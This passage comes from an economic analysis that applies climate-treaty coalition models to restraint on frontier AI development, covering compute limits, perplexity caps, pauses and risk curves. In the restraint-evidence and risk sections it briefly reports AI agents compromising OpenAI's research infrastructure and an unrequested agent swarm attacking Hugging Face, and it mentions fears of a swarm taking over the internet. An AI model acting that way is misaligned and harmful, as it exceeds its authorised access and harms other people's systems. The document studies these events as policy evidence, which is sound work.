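1. A coalition of n countries adds to the total until one more unit is worth 1 to its members combined. This gives r = (nα)^(1/(1−α)).
2. Outsiders contribute nothing, because the total is already higher than any of them would choose to pay for.
3. If the members split the cost equally, each pays exactly the fraction α of its benefit and keeps the fraction 1 − α. An outsider keeps the whole benefit.
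4. The n-th country therefore joins only if its arrival multiplies the benefit by at least 1/(1 − α).

In symbols, the condition is

(n/(n − 1))^(α/(1−α)) ≥ 1/(1 − α)

The left side is also the factor by which each member's contribution rises when the n-th country joins. With α = 0.9, members keep a tenth of their benefit, so a country joins only if doing so multiplies each member's contribution by at least ten. A fourth country joins because it would multiply contributions by 13, but a fifth stays out because it would multiply them by only 7.

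| α | Benefit when total contributions double | Stable size | Welfare with ten countries, as a share of full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | 2 | 36% |
| 0.8 | × 1.74 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | × 1.87 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 0.97 | × 1.96 | 9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | × 1.99 | 22 | 100% (all ten join) |

These figures agree with the main results that Accinelli and colleagues prove. As α rises, the stable coalition grows from one country to all N, and the gap between full cooperation and none grows without limit. The stable coalition achieves a share of full-cooperation welfare that first falls and then rises, and is lowest when the coalition has roughly N/e members, where e is about 2.72. For ten countries, N/e is about 3.7, and the condition above puts the low point at four or five members.

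Accinelli and colleagues stress that welfare can stay far below the full-cooperation level even with a single free rider and a great deal to gain. In the row for α = 0.97, nine countries out of ten cooperate, achieve 14 per cent of the possible welfare, and each end up with 3 per cent of what the tenth country gets. They doubt that anyone could persuade countries to join on those terms. A coalition of this kind still does much better than no coalition. When α = 0.9, the four members raise total welfare to more than 180,000 times its level without a coalition.

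This family also shows that the curvature of marginal cost can only partly explain coalition size. Marginal cost here is completely flat. The 1990s models that combined flat marginal cost with quadratic benefits predicted no coalition at all, because quadratic benefits stop growing at a fixed total and leave a larger coalition little to add. Karp and Simon could explain coalition size by costs alone because their main result assumed linear benefits. When benefits level off, coalition size also depends on how they level off.

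*Stable coalition formation through bargaining for the preservation of public goods* (Accinelli, Afsar and colleagues, 2025) lets countries value the good differently. The countries that value it most form a stable coalition, which is usually smaller than it would be if all countries were alike. The paradox disappears when α is high enough for everyone to join, or when the countries left outside care so little about the good that their absence matters little. By contrast, *The anti-paradox of cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2019) finds that differences between countries can make full cooperation stable, with very large gains, if the countries that benefit most can also contribute at the lowest cost.

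### One more member has to change what everyone does

In both families, a large coalition is stable only if the last member to join multiplies everyone's contribution. For a coalition of ten, the tenth country must raise each member's contribution about 30-fold with power-function costs and about 35-fold with power-function benefits. In Karp and Simon's kinked example, the factor was eight. In the on/off model, the other members abate nothing until the last country joins, and then they abate fully.

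The one exception among the cases so far is Karp and Simon's smallest cost reduction, which makes joining cost almost nothing. Where joining is expensive, a country will join only if it expects the others to give up most of their effort without it.

The remaining members' reaction need not come from costs and benefits. They might give up for some other reason, and a theorist could simply assume that they do.

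### If one departure ended the agreement

Theorists in a separate tradition, which treats treaties as cooperative games, make this assumption. In Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens's work from the 1990s, a country that leaves the full coalition expects the whole agreement to collapse. In the earlier five-country example with linear benefits and quadratic costs, each country gets 25 if all cooperate and 9 if none do. A country that left would lose 16, whereas under the usual rule it would gain 8. With identical countries, the expected collapse deters leaving under any cost and benefit functions that leave something to gain from cooperating.

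The same contrast appears outside treaty theory. Sánchez-Pagés (2007), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, studied groups that spend resources competing for a prize. No group is stable if the remaining members stay together after one defects, but even a group of everyone can be stable if a defection makes the group collapse.

In the handbook chapter *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) points to the same assumption in the participation game. A member benefits from leaving partly because the remaining members keep cooperating and reduce their contributions only somewhat.

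But the threat of collapse has the same weakness as the Grim strategy. If one of the five countries leaves, the other four can still get 18 each by cooperating, but they would have to accept 9 to carry out the threat. Several economists have since looked for reasons why the remaining members might want to stop cooperating.

### Starting the negotiations again

In Karp and Sakamoto's model, countries can reopen the agreement in every period. If any country refuses to keep the current coalition, the coalition dissolves and the countries play the participation game again. They don't know which stable coalition will emerge, but they all hold the same beliefs about how likely each one is. A discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period, measures how much countries care about the future.

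Impatient countries form and dissolve small coalitions endlessly. If countries are patient enough, large coalitions are also possible, and a large one lasts once it has formed. Members drop a small coalition because they hope for a better one, or for a chance to be outside it.

Take fifteen countries, with each unit of abatement worth 1 to every country and a cost of q²/2. In a single round, three would join. If all fifteen cooperate, each gets 112.5 per period. A country that leaves gets 196.5 for one period, while the other fourteen get 99 each. What happens next depends on how those fourteen rate a fresh start:

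- If they expect it to bring them less than 99 per period on average, they keep their agreement, and leaving has paid off.
- If they expect more than 99, they dissolve the agreement, and the country that left loses its free ride.
- If everyone expects far more than 99, the free ride is worth taking anyway, because another good agreement will soon follow.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected value has to lie between 99 and about 103. Each new round must therefore have a 37 to 47 per cent chance of bringing all fifteen together. Karp and Sakamoto call this belief "sober optimism".

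With quadratic costs, a single round of negotiation never supports more than three members, but repeated rounds can support all fifteen if the discount factor is above 0.861. If countries discount the future at 3 per cent a year, the rounds can be no more than about five years apart. For a coalition of 200, the discount factor must be about 0.99, which puts the rounds about four months apart.

The curvature of costs also has a different effect here. With a discount factor of 0.85, all fifteen countries can sustain cooperation once γ is above 2.3, although costs this convex allow only two members in a single round. For on/off abatement, suppose full abatement costs a country 1 and is worth v to every country. A large coalition then requires a discount factor above 1 − v, whatever its size. Countries therefore need less patience when abatement is more valuable, which reverses the inverse claim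 even though the payoffs of a single round are the same.

These results identify possible outcomes, and there are often several. In the on/off case with fifteen countries and v = 0.475, discount factors between 0.525 and 0.777 allow one equilibrium in which only three countries ever cooperate and others in which as many as fifteen do. The required beliefs can also be very exact. With quadratic costs and a discount factor of 0.7, a coalition of seven can last only if everyone believes its chance of forming in each round is between 10.7 and 11.3 per cent. With a factor of 0.6, only a coalition of five can last, and its chance is at most 0.5 per cent, so the countries would wait at least 200 rounds for it on average. Karp and Sakamoto answer that equilibria which tolerate a wider range of beliefs are more likely to occur, and that for very patient countries the coalition of all countries tolerates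 the widest range.

Barrett would object that this outcome isn't renegotiation-proof, because countries can spend many rounds in small coalitions when all of them would prefer a large one. Karp and Sakamoto reply that countries can't simply switch to the large coalition. Each outsider would rather wait for another to join, and existing members also want to leave once membership can change.

### Waiting for the missing country

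Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, get large coalitions from a simpler change. Countries negotiate a permanent agreement, and if the members present prefer not to sign, everyone loses a period before trying again.

In the on/off example where abating costs 3.50 and each country's abatement is worth 2 to each of the five, only two countries join in a single round. Suppose everyone expects all five to sign, but one stays away. The other four could sign without it and get 4.50 each in every period, or they could wait, get nothing for one period, and then get 6.50 each in every later period under the full agreement. They wait if the discount factor is above 4.50/6.50, or about 0.69. The missing country then gains nothing by staying away, because it also loses a period of cooperation.

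Kováč and Schmidt conclude that the pessimistic results depend heavily on countries having only one chance to negotiate. They regard their conditions as much milder than those Karp and Simon needed. That seems fair for small groups, but in a world of 200 countries with the same costs and benefits, 199 would have to delay the entire treaty to get the last one to join. They would do so only if the discount factor were at least about 0.995, which at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year means negotiating again within two months.

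The result also depends on the four being unable to sign an agreement that lasts only one period. If they could, they would get 4.50 in the meantime instead of nothing, and the missing country would again do better by staying out, getting 8 instead of the 6.50 it gets as a member. Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that allowing repeated short agreements without delay brings back the conditions of the one-shot game, and that such models are sensitive to these details. They suggest that real negotiations may be just as sensitive, which might help explain why the Copenhagen climate summit failed and the Paris one succeeded.

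### Agreements whose length the members choose

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, had already allowed short agreements and still found large coalitions, because short agreements discourage investment in their model. Countries both limit emissions and invest in green technology, but the treaty covers only emissions. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter limit at the next talks. Countries expect this and invest too little when talks are near. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and a long agreement avoids it.

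If a country stays out for a period, the rest may sign only a short agreement so that the country can join the next one. Members then invest as little as they would without a treaty. The country that stayed out also suffers from the extra emissions, so it may decide that staying out isn't worth it.

Harstad's chapter gives two upper limits on the size m of a stable coalition. One ensures that the remaining members prefer to wait for the missing country, and the other that the country prefers to join:

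m ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √[(χ + δ)/(χ + 1)])

m ≤ 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ)

Here δ is the discount factor and χ is the cost of investing in technology relative to the cost of using less energy. The second limit applies only when χ is greater than δ. With δ = 0.9, the largest stable coalition is as follows.

| χ | Largest stable coalition |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 |

The underlying functions are linear and quadratic, so the extra members don't come from an unusual cost curve. But the result still depends heavily on the payoffs. Doubling χ from 1 to 2 shrinks the largest coalition from 21 members to four. If the treaty could also cover investments, the hold-up problem would disappear and the limit would return to three. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add a second technology that countries can install quickly. If that technology is cheap enough, short agreements do little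 harm, and large coalitions again fail to form.

### A price for leaving

Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) state the case against the stability rule most strongly, in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*. They describe the small size of coalitions as "entirely driven by the internal and external stability concepts".

Their own model keeps both conditions and adds a penalty for leaving, such as harm to a country's reputation. Countries join or leave one at a time until none wants to switch. Benefits from emitting and damage from pollution are both quadratic, and some countries suffer no damage. Without the penalty, a stable coalition never has more than two members.

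In their example, pollution harms three of the four countries. All four stay in the agreement if leaving costs at least 1.424, the amount the unharmed country would otherwise gain by leaving. That is about a third of the total gains from full cooperation, 4.1. Even with this exit cost, the full agreement seldom forms. The process ends in a pair of harmed countries 81 per cent of the time, because a third harmed country still doesn't want to join a pair. All four join only if the unharmed country happens to start the coalition, which has a probability of 19 per cent.

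A cost of leaving changes the payoffs, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the stability rule. The wording is also too strong, because under the same two conditions Karp and Simon's kinked costs support ten members out of ten, as does a power function with γ = 1.03. Harstad, who has done much to show what other rules can do, attributes the specific limit of three to linear and quadratic functions.

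Functional form alone doesn't explain small coalitions either. Quadratic costs support fifteen members when countries can reopen the agreement, and more than twenty when they can choose its length. Small coalitions require both payoffs that lead the remaining members to cut back only a little after a departure and a rule that stops them from responding in any other way.

Which assumption is more doubtful depends on what treaty members do when a country walks away, and the best-known case can be read two ways. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, went ahead after the United States rejected it and survived Canada's withdrawal in 2011, which fits the usual rule about how members behave. In Karp and Sakamoto's reading of the longer history, however, the absence of the United States and the lack of obligations for China and India led countries to negotiate again and eventually reach the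 Paris Agreement of 2015. If they are right, members abandoned a small agreement for a larger one, but it took them well over a decade, and a country that stayed out had a free ride for most of that time.

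## What is known about the costs and benefits of holding back frontier AI

In the environmental models, countries contribute tonnes of abatement, and a tonne counts the same whichever country cuts it. Frontier AI restraint has no agreed equivalent unit. Current proposals limit different things, and the choice of what to limit affects whether marginal cost is convex, flat or concave.

### Four ways to measure restraint

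Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computing power, or compute, from research that makes models more capable to other uses, mainly serving customers. In their example, this research takes 66 per cent of a company's compute without pacing and 20 per cent with it. Companies would measure their compute in a common unit, such as the equivalent of one H100 (a widely used Nvidia chip), and publish how they split it for outside auditors to check. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

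In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety work. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on pace, and their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

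In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers commit not to build models with perplexity below a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches an agreed milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It would be measured after the first stage of training (pretraining) and before later stages teach the model to do tasks. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

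The fourth kind is a full stop. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The participation game adds up what each country contributes, and most of these measures don't add up.

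| Measure | Two leading countries each contribute | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 500,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Delay | 6 months | The frontier arrives 6 months later, not 12 |
| Ceiling | The same limit | The limit itself; if they differ, the looser one |
| Pause | A complete stop | Two fewer countries at the frontier |

If only one of two equal leaders waits six months, the frontier may advance just as quickly. Percentages of compute also can't be added across countries, because a tenth of one country's chips can exceed another country's whole stock.

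Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because their models split text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 90. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their log-perplexities, or errors per token, are 0.69 and 0.50, and only the second appears to have crossed the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to test their models on the same text.

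The amount of progress held back by a month of delay also varies over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's published figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. By this measure, a one-month delay in late 2026 held back as much progress as a seven-month delay would have in 2024. The figures cover only 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is a measurement artefact.

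### How the unit changes the curve

Suppose the value a country gets from compute grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. A country with x₀ units that gives up q of them then bears the cost

C(q) = a[ln x₀ − ln(x₀ − q)]

where a sets the scale. Its marginal cost is

C′(q) = a/(x₀ − q)

which rises ever faster as q approaches x₀.

| Compute given up | Marginal cost (1 at the start) | Total cost, in units of a |
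|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.61 |

Marginal cost is therefore convex, the shape that led to small coalitions in Karp and Simon's proposition.

The same sacrifice has a constant marginal cost when measured in halvings of compute, because each halving costs 0.69a. Marginal cost is also constant per month of delay if the frontier's compute doubles at regular intervals, because a delay of one doubling time is equivalent to one halving.

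Both graphs are correct, because a change of unit bends the benefit curve as well as the cost curve and so can't change what countries would do. But it changes what an assumption such as "benefits are linear" means. If each chip withdrawn anywhere in the world lowers the risk by the same amount, benefits are linear in compute, and the convex cost curve is the one to use. If each month of delay by the whole world lowers the risk by the same amount, benefits are linear in months, but then no sum of national contributions determines the benefit, so the standard game doesn't apply.

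When restraint is measured in compute, whether its marginal cost is convex or concave depends on how the value of an extra unit falls as a country acquires more. If that value falls steeply at first and then more gently, marginal cost is convex. This happens when the total value of compute is proportional to its logarithm, or to compute raised to a power between zero and one. Marginal cost is concave only if the value of an extra unit falls ever faster as compute grows, as it might for a country nearing the point where more chips hardly help.

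### Evidence on what restraint would cost

The logarithm is an assumption, since nobody has measured what compute is worth to a state, though researchers have measured several related quantities.

Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, a growth rate of about 7.5 times a year. If growth came entirely from better models, a one-month delay would leave revenue about 15 per cent lower at every later date than it would be without the delay. This probably overstates the loss, since companies could keep finding customers for their existing models. In Dean and Larsen's example, pacing frees compute to serve those customers.

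Better algorithms have weakened the link between compute and capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that the low figure undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

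With logarithmic returns, better algorithms don't change the cost of giving up a given share of compute. If an advance makes every operation twice as productive, a country gains a × ln 2 whether or not it has cut back. But a cap set as a fixed number of operations allows greater capabilities each year as algorithms improve, so the same agreement can restrain AI less while costing a country as much as before.

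A ceiling on perplexity has a different gap, because it would not limit capability gains made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. A ceiling at GPT-4's level would have constrained OpenAI very little in that time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

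Some direct evidence of the effects of restraint also comes from a company that restricted itself. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra models again. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), compute for Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent over the next week, but compute for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the compute in those workloads and that the total fell by about 2 per cent.

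So the first steps of a narrow restriction can cost little, and also achieve little, because researchers find other uses for the chips. OpenAI measured where compute went, and the loss in value may have been larger than those measurements imply, since researchers presumably had reasons for preferring Astra. Data from one week at one company can't show how costs would rise once a limit covered every model.

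### Research that speeds itself up

AI now does part of the work of improving AI. In a November follow-up also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time on complex code for running models.

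METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to three times plausible, according to a summary by Globaia. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speedup, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

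Estimates differ on how much a slower research workforce would reduce progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require about ten times the productivity gain that AI had given its researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets that as a 40-fold speedup in research labour and argues that about fivefold would be enough.

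If the pace of progress is a power function of the speed of researchers' work, Anthropic's figure implies an exponent of about 0.19 and Redwood's about 0.43. Halving researchers' speed would cut the pace of progress by 12 per cent with the first exponent and 26 per cent with the second. The estimated cost of restraint therefore depends considerably on which figure is used, but marginal cost is convex in either case because both exponents are below 1.

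That calculation leaves out feedback. If more capable AI speeds up the research that produces the next generation, a developer that falls slightly behind may fall further behind every month. With strong enough feedback, the first units of restraint cost the most and marginal cost falls from there, so a developer has little reason to restrain itself only partially. Karp and Simon's theorem excludes falling marginal costs. METR's estimate shows that feedback exists, but not that it is this strong.

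### Falling behind a rival

In the participation game, a country's cost depends only on its own contribution. A government considering AI restraint also worries about its position relative to others. Amodei argues that coordinating the pace of development would give developers time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

Whether that makes restraint easier to sustain again depends on the function. Suppose a country values its own compute x at a ln x and its position against a rival with compute y at b ln(x/y). If it halves its compute alone, it loses (a + b) ln 2. If both halve theirs, each loses only a ln 2. But once the rival has cut, the country still avoids losing (a + b) ln 2 by refusing to follow. The rival's cut benefits the country without changing its best choice, so the temptation to free-ride remains, and it is stronger than if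 countries cared only about their own compute.

A prize for being ahead works differently. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and its rival has 80. The leader loses the prize if it halves its compute alone, but if both halve, it stays ahead by 50 to 40. The rival's restraint therefore reduces what the leader gives up by holding back, much as others' adoption lowered the cost of switching in the models of clean technology. But the leader's restraint gives the rival a reason to defect, since the rival could take the prize by returning to 80 after the leader had cut to 50. The race for a decisive lead could therefore help or hurt an agreement, and both conclusions depend on assumptions about what a lead is worth.

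### When restraint becomes all or nothing

Even with logarithmic returns, one large jump in capability can make partial restraint unattractive. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and a = 10, and that having at least 90 units lets it build an automated AI researcher worth another 20. Giving up the first ten units reduces its benefit by about 1.05. Giving up slightly more reduces it by another 20, after which the loss grows slowly again, reaching a total of about 36 when the country has given up 80 units.

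If each unit of restraint is worth a fixed amount to whoever decides, and that amount is between 0.11 and about 0.50, the best choice is to give up exactly ten units and keep the automated researcher. Just above 0.50, the best choice jumps to 80 units. No value makes an amount between 10 and 80 units the best choice. A coalition counts the benefit to all its members, so as it grows, its members would at some size go from giving up a tenth of their compute to giving up four-fifths.

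If the jump is gradual, so that value follows an S-shaped curve, marginal cost rises to a peak instead of spiking. The rise slows just before the peak, so marginal cost is concave there. This is the best argument that AI restraint could have the favourable bend in Karp and Simon's model, but marginal cost falls after the peak, which their model doesn't allow. Nobody knows how wide the concave stretch would be or whether members of a large coalition would be on it.

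A fixed cost of stopping has a similar effect. If the example has no automated researcher but any restraint costs 5, for instance because teams have to rebuild the way they work, the country gives up nothing until each unit is worth about 0.24, then gives up 58 units at once. OpenAI's experience in July suggests that such costs exist. Its compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reconfigured their work for a more secure environment, and some research resumed under the stronger controls. OpenAI didn't put a value on the disruption.

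A legal pause is all-or-nothing by definition, but that does not determine what countries would choose without one. A treaty could completely ban an activity that countries would otherwise reduce gradually.

### How restraint affects risk

There has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate the benefits of restraint, so every benefit curve is an assumption. Risk could fall smoothly as total restraint increases, fall only when restraint reaches a threshold, or depend mainly on the least careful developer.

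The economist Charles Jones uses a smooth function in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Catastrophe strikes with a constant probability δ in each year that society uses advanced AI, so the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT). AI also makes consumption grow at a rate g. In his example, δ is 1 per cent and g is 10 per cent. If the benefit of extra consumption grows with its logarithm, it is best to use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. If the benefit levels off faster, as economists often assume, it is best to use AI for about four and a half years, with a 4 per cent risk. The assumptions about the technology are the same in both cases, so the ninefold difference comes from how quickly the benefit is assumed to level off. The model has a single decision-maker, so it has no free riding.

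A threshold would exist if developers could control AI up to some level of capability and lost control beyond it. Pachocki's range of 0.68–0.70 is a possible marker for new capabilities, but no measurement connects it to a loss of control. As in the climate models, uncertainty about where the threshold lies would make expected damage rise gradually instead of jumping at a single point.

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which the risk of disaster depends on the winner's level of safety. Each team has capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins, and disaster follows with probability 1 − s, using the winner's s. By assumption, safety reduces a team's speed one for one and reduces the risk linearly. If a team with capability 1.0 chooses safety of 0.6, a team with capability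 0.7 can beat it by choosing 0.2, and the risk of disaster is then 80 per cent. A losing team's safety doesn't reduce the risk unless it changes who wins. Rivals also trade safety for speed in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, and in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager.

A simpler calculation shows how the smooth case and the least-careful case are related. Suppose each of five developers independently has the same chance of causing a catastrophe, and stopping one removes its share of the risk.

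| Developers stopped | Total risk if each poses 2% | Total risk if each poses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 7.8% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 75% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

When each developer poses a small risk, each one that stops reduces the total risk by about two percentage points, so the benefits are nearly linear. When each poses a large risk, the first to stop reduces the total by about three points and the last by 50. People who think frontier AI is very dangerous should therefore expect much of the benefit to come from the last developers to stop, while those who think the risk is small can reasonably assume linear benefits. People in these debates usually make separate assumptions about the level of risk and the shape of the benefit curve, but here the level of risk determines the shape.

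It also matters whether the risks from different developers are independent. If all developers use methods with the same hidden flaw, and any one of them could trigger the catastrophe, then stopping four out of five does not reduce the risk.

In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The attack did little damage, but it supports the view that a single careless developer can harm others. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The incident does not show how restraint by other developers would change the likelihood of such harm.

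The benefits also depend on what happens when restraint ends. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that almost every way of slowing AI builds up an overhang, an unused capacity for fast progress. Under a perplexity limit, companies keep discovering better algorithms that they can't yet use. Under compute reallocation, they keep chips that they could quickly return to research. If they only delay deployment, the more capable models already exist. A company that abandoned the limit could then recover much of the progress it had given up.

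A burst of progress after a slowdown reduces both the lasting cost of restraint to the developer and the lasting benefit to everyone else. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful overall only if the later burst does more damage than the extra time prevented. They still favour a perplexity limit, preferably one that also restricts algorithmic research. The value of the extra time depends on how much safety work gets done in it, and no one has measured how the two are related.

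### When some states see restraint as a harm

All these benefit curves assume that every country wants more restraint than it gets, but some may want less. Amodei hopes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A government that shared this hope and saw little danger in AI would regard another country's slowdown as a loss.

Ansink and Weikard (2025), in *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, model this situation with what the economist Martin Weitzman called "gobs", things that are good for some and bad for others. Each player i has a preferred level βᵢ of the gob G, and can push the level up or down by contributing a positive or negative amount gᵢ. Its payoff is

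βᵢG − G²/2 − gᵢ²/2

The functions are quadratic, as in much of the treaty literature. If one player prefers a level of −1 and the other prefers 1, each pushes one unit in its own direction and the level stays at 0. An agreement to do nothing would keep it there and save both players the effort.

Ansink and Weikard find that, for any number of players, the coalition of all players is stable unless the players are identical or nearly identical. With identical players and quadratic functions, stable coalitions have the familiar limit of two members. Players in their model can pay each other, so a coalition is stable if its total payoff is at least the sum of what each member would get by leaving. Players who disagree can save effort by cooperating, and those savings fund the compensation.

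An earlier version by Ansink and Weikard (2023) gives an example with four players who prefer levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without an agreement, the first pushes the level down by one unit while the third and fourth push it up by one and two, giving a level of 2. If all four cooperate, each contributes 0.59 and the level is 2.35. The coalition of all four is the only stable one. It raises total payoff by 2.76, with about five-sixths of the gain coming from lower costs and the rest from a level that suits the players better. The first two players are worse off before payments, so the others have to compensate them.

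In AI, a negative contribution might be a subsidy for faster development or the release of methods that help other developers advance. The analogy holds best if risk depends on total restraint, so that one country's acceleration can cancel another's slowdown. It also requires countries to agree on payments and keep making them. If those conditions hold, disagreement about how dangerous AI is could make a broad agreement easier to form, with the more worried countries paying the less worried ones. But that agreement might produce only slightly more restraint than there would have been without it.

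## Which coalition sizes the models give for frontier AI

Models of climate treaties usually have to account for nearly 200 countries, but only a handful of states could build frontier AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model only two states because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that restraint could start with a deal between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says every state able to host frontier development would probably sign.

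The table shows the models' results for five identical states. The last column gives the share of the gains from full cooperation that the stable coalition secures.

| What the states limit, and on what assumptions | Stable coalition | Share of gains |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, logarithmic returns, a first cut worth making alone | 2 | 30% |
| Compute, logarithmic returns, a first cut costing a state 3.5 times its own benefit | 4 | 50% |
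| Linear benefits and quadratic costs | 3 | 45% |
| The same, with slightly convex marginal cost | 2 | 18% |
| Compute, with one large jump in capability | 2 to 5 | 37–100% |
| Full pause, costing a state 1.5 to 4.5 times its own benefit | 2 to 5 | 40–100% |
| Known red line that all five must respect | 5 | 100% |
| Red line that might require anything from one state to five | 2 | 40% |
| Full pause, much cheaper when others pause | 5 | 100% |
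| Full pause, somewhat cheaper when others pause | 4 | 60% |

### Limits on compute

Suppose each doubling of compute is worth the same to a state, and each unit of compute that any state gives up is worth the same to all of them. With the scale of costs set by a, as before, Karp and Simon's formula for the joiner's gain reduces to

g(n) = a(1 − ln n)

This is 0.31a for the second member and −0.10a for the third, so two states join. The result doesn't depend on how much compute the states have or how dangerous AI is, as long as each state would gain from making at least a small cut alone.

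That condition may well fail. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's objection that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and a government that agrees will not make even a small cut alone. If the first unit of cuts costs a state k times what the state gains from it, with k at least 1, the stable coalition has k·e^(1/k) members, rounded down. That gives two members when k is 1.5 and four when it is 3.5. So the coalition grows as states become more reluctant to act alone, but when k is 3.5, each of the four members gives up only an eighth of its compute.

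A large jump in capability also permits larger coalitions. In the earlier example, a state had 100 units of compute, and keeping 90 of them let it build an automated researcher. Suppose each unit given up is worth 0.12 to every state. A coalition of four would give up only ten units per member, and its members would keep their automated researchers, as outsiders do. A coalition of five would give up 83 units per member. A state that left the coalition of five would save 37 in costs but lose 44 in benefits, because the other four would then give up only ten units each, so all five stay. If each unit is worth 0.15, 0.20 or 0.30, the stable coalition has four, three or two members respectively.

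### How small is small when few states matter

With linear benefits and quadratic costs, the stable coalition has three members. That is few in a world of 200 countries, but it may include every state that matters for AI. The table shows the share of possible gains that the stable coalition secures.

| Capable states | Quadratic costs (up to three members) | Marginal cost barely convex (two members) | Logarithmic returns (two members) |
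|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 67% | 28% | 40% |
| 5 | 45% | 18% | 30% |

With three capable states, the model predicts that all three join, but the third is indifferent between joining and staying out. If marginal cost curves upward even slightly, the third stays out and the gain is halved. The prediction that all three join is therefore fragile, although two of the three always secure at least half of the gains.

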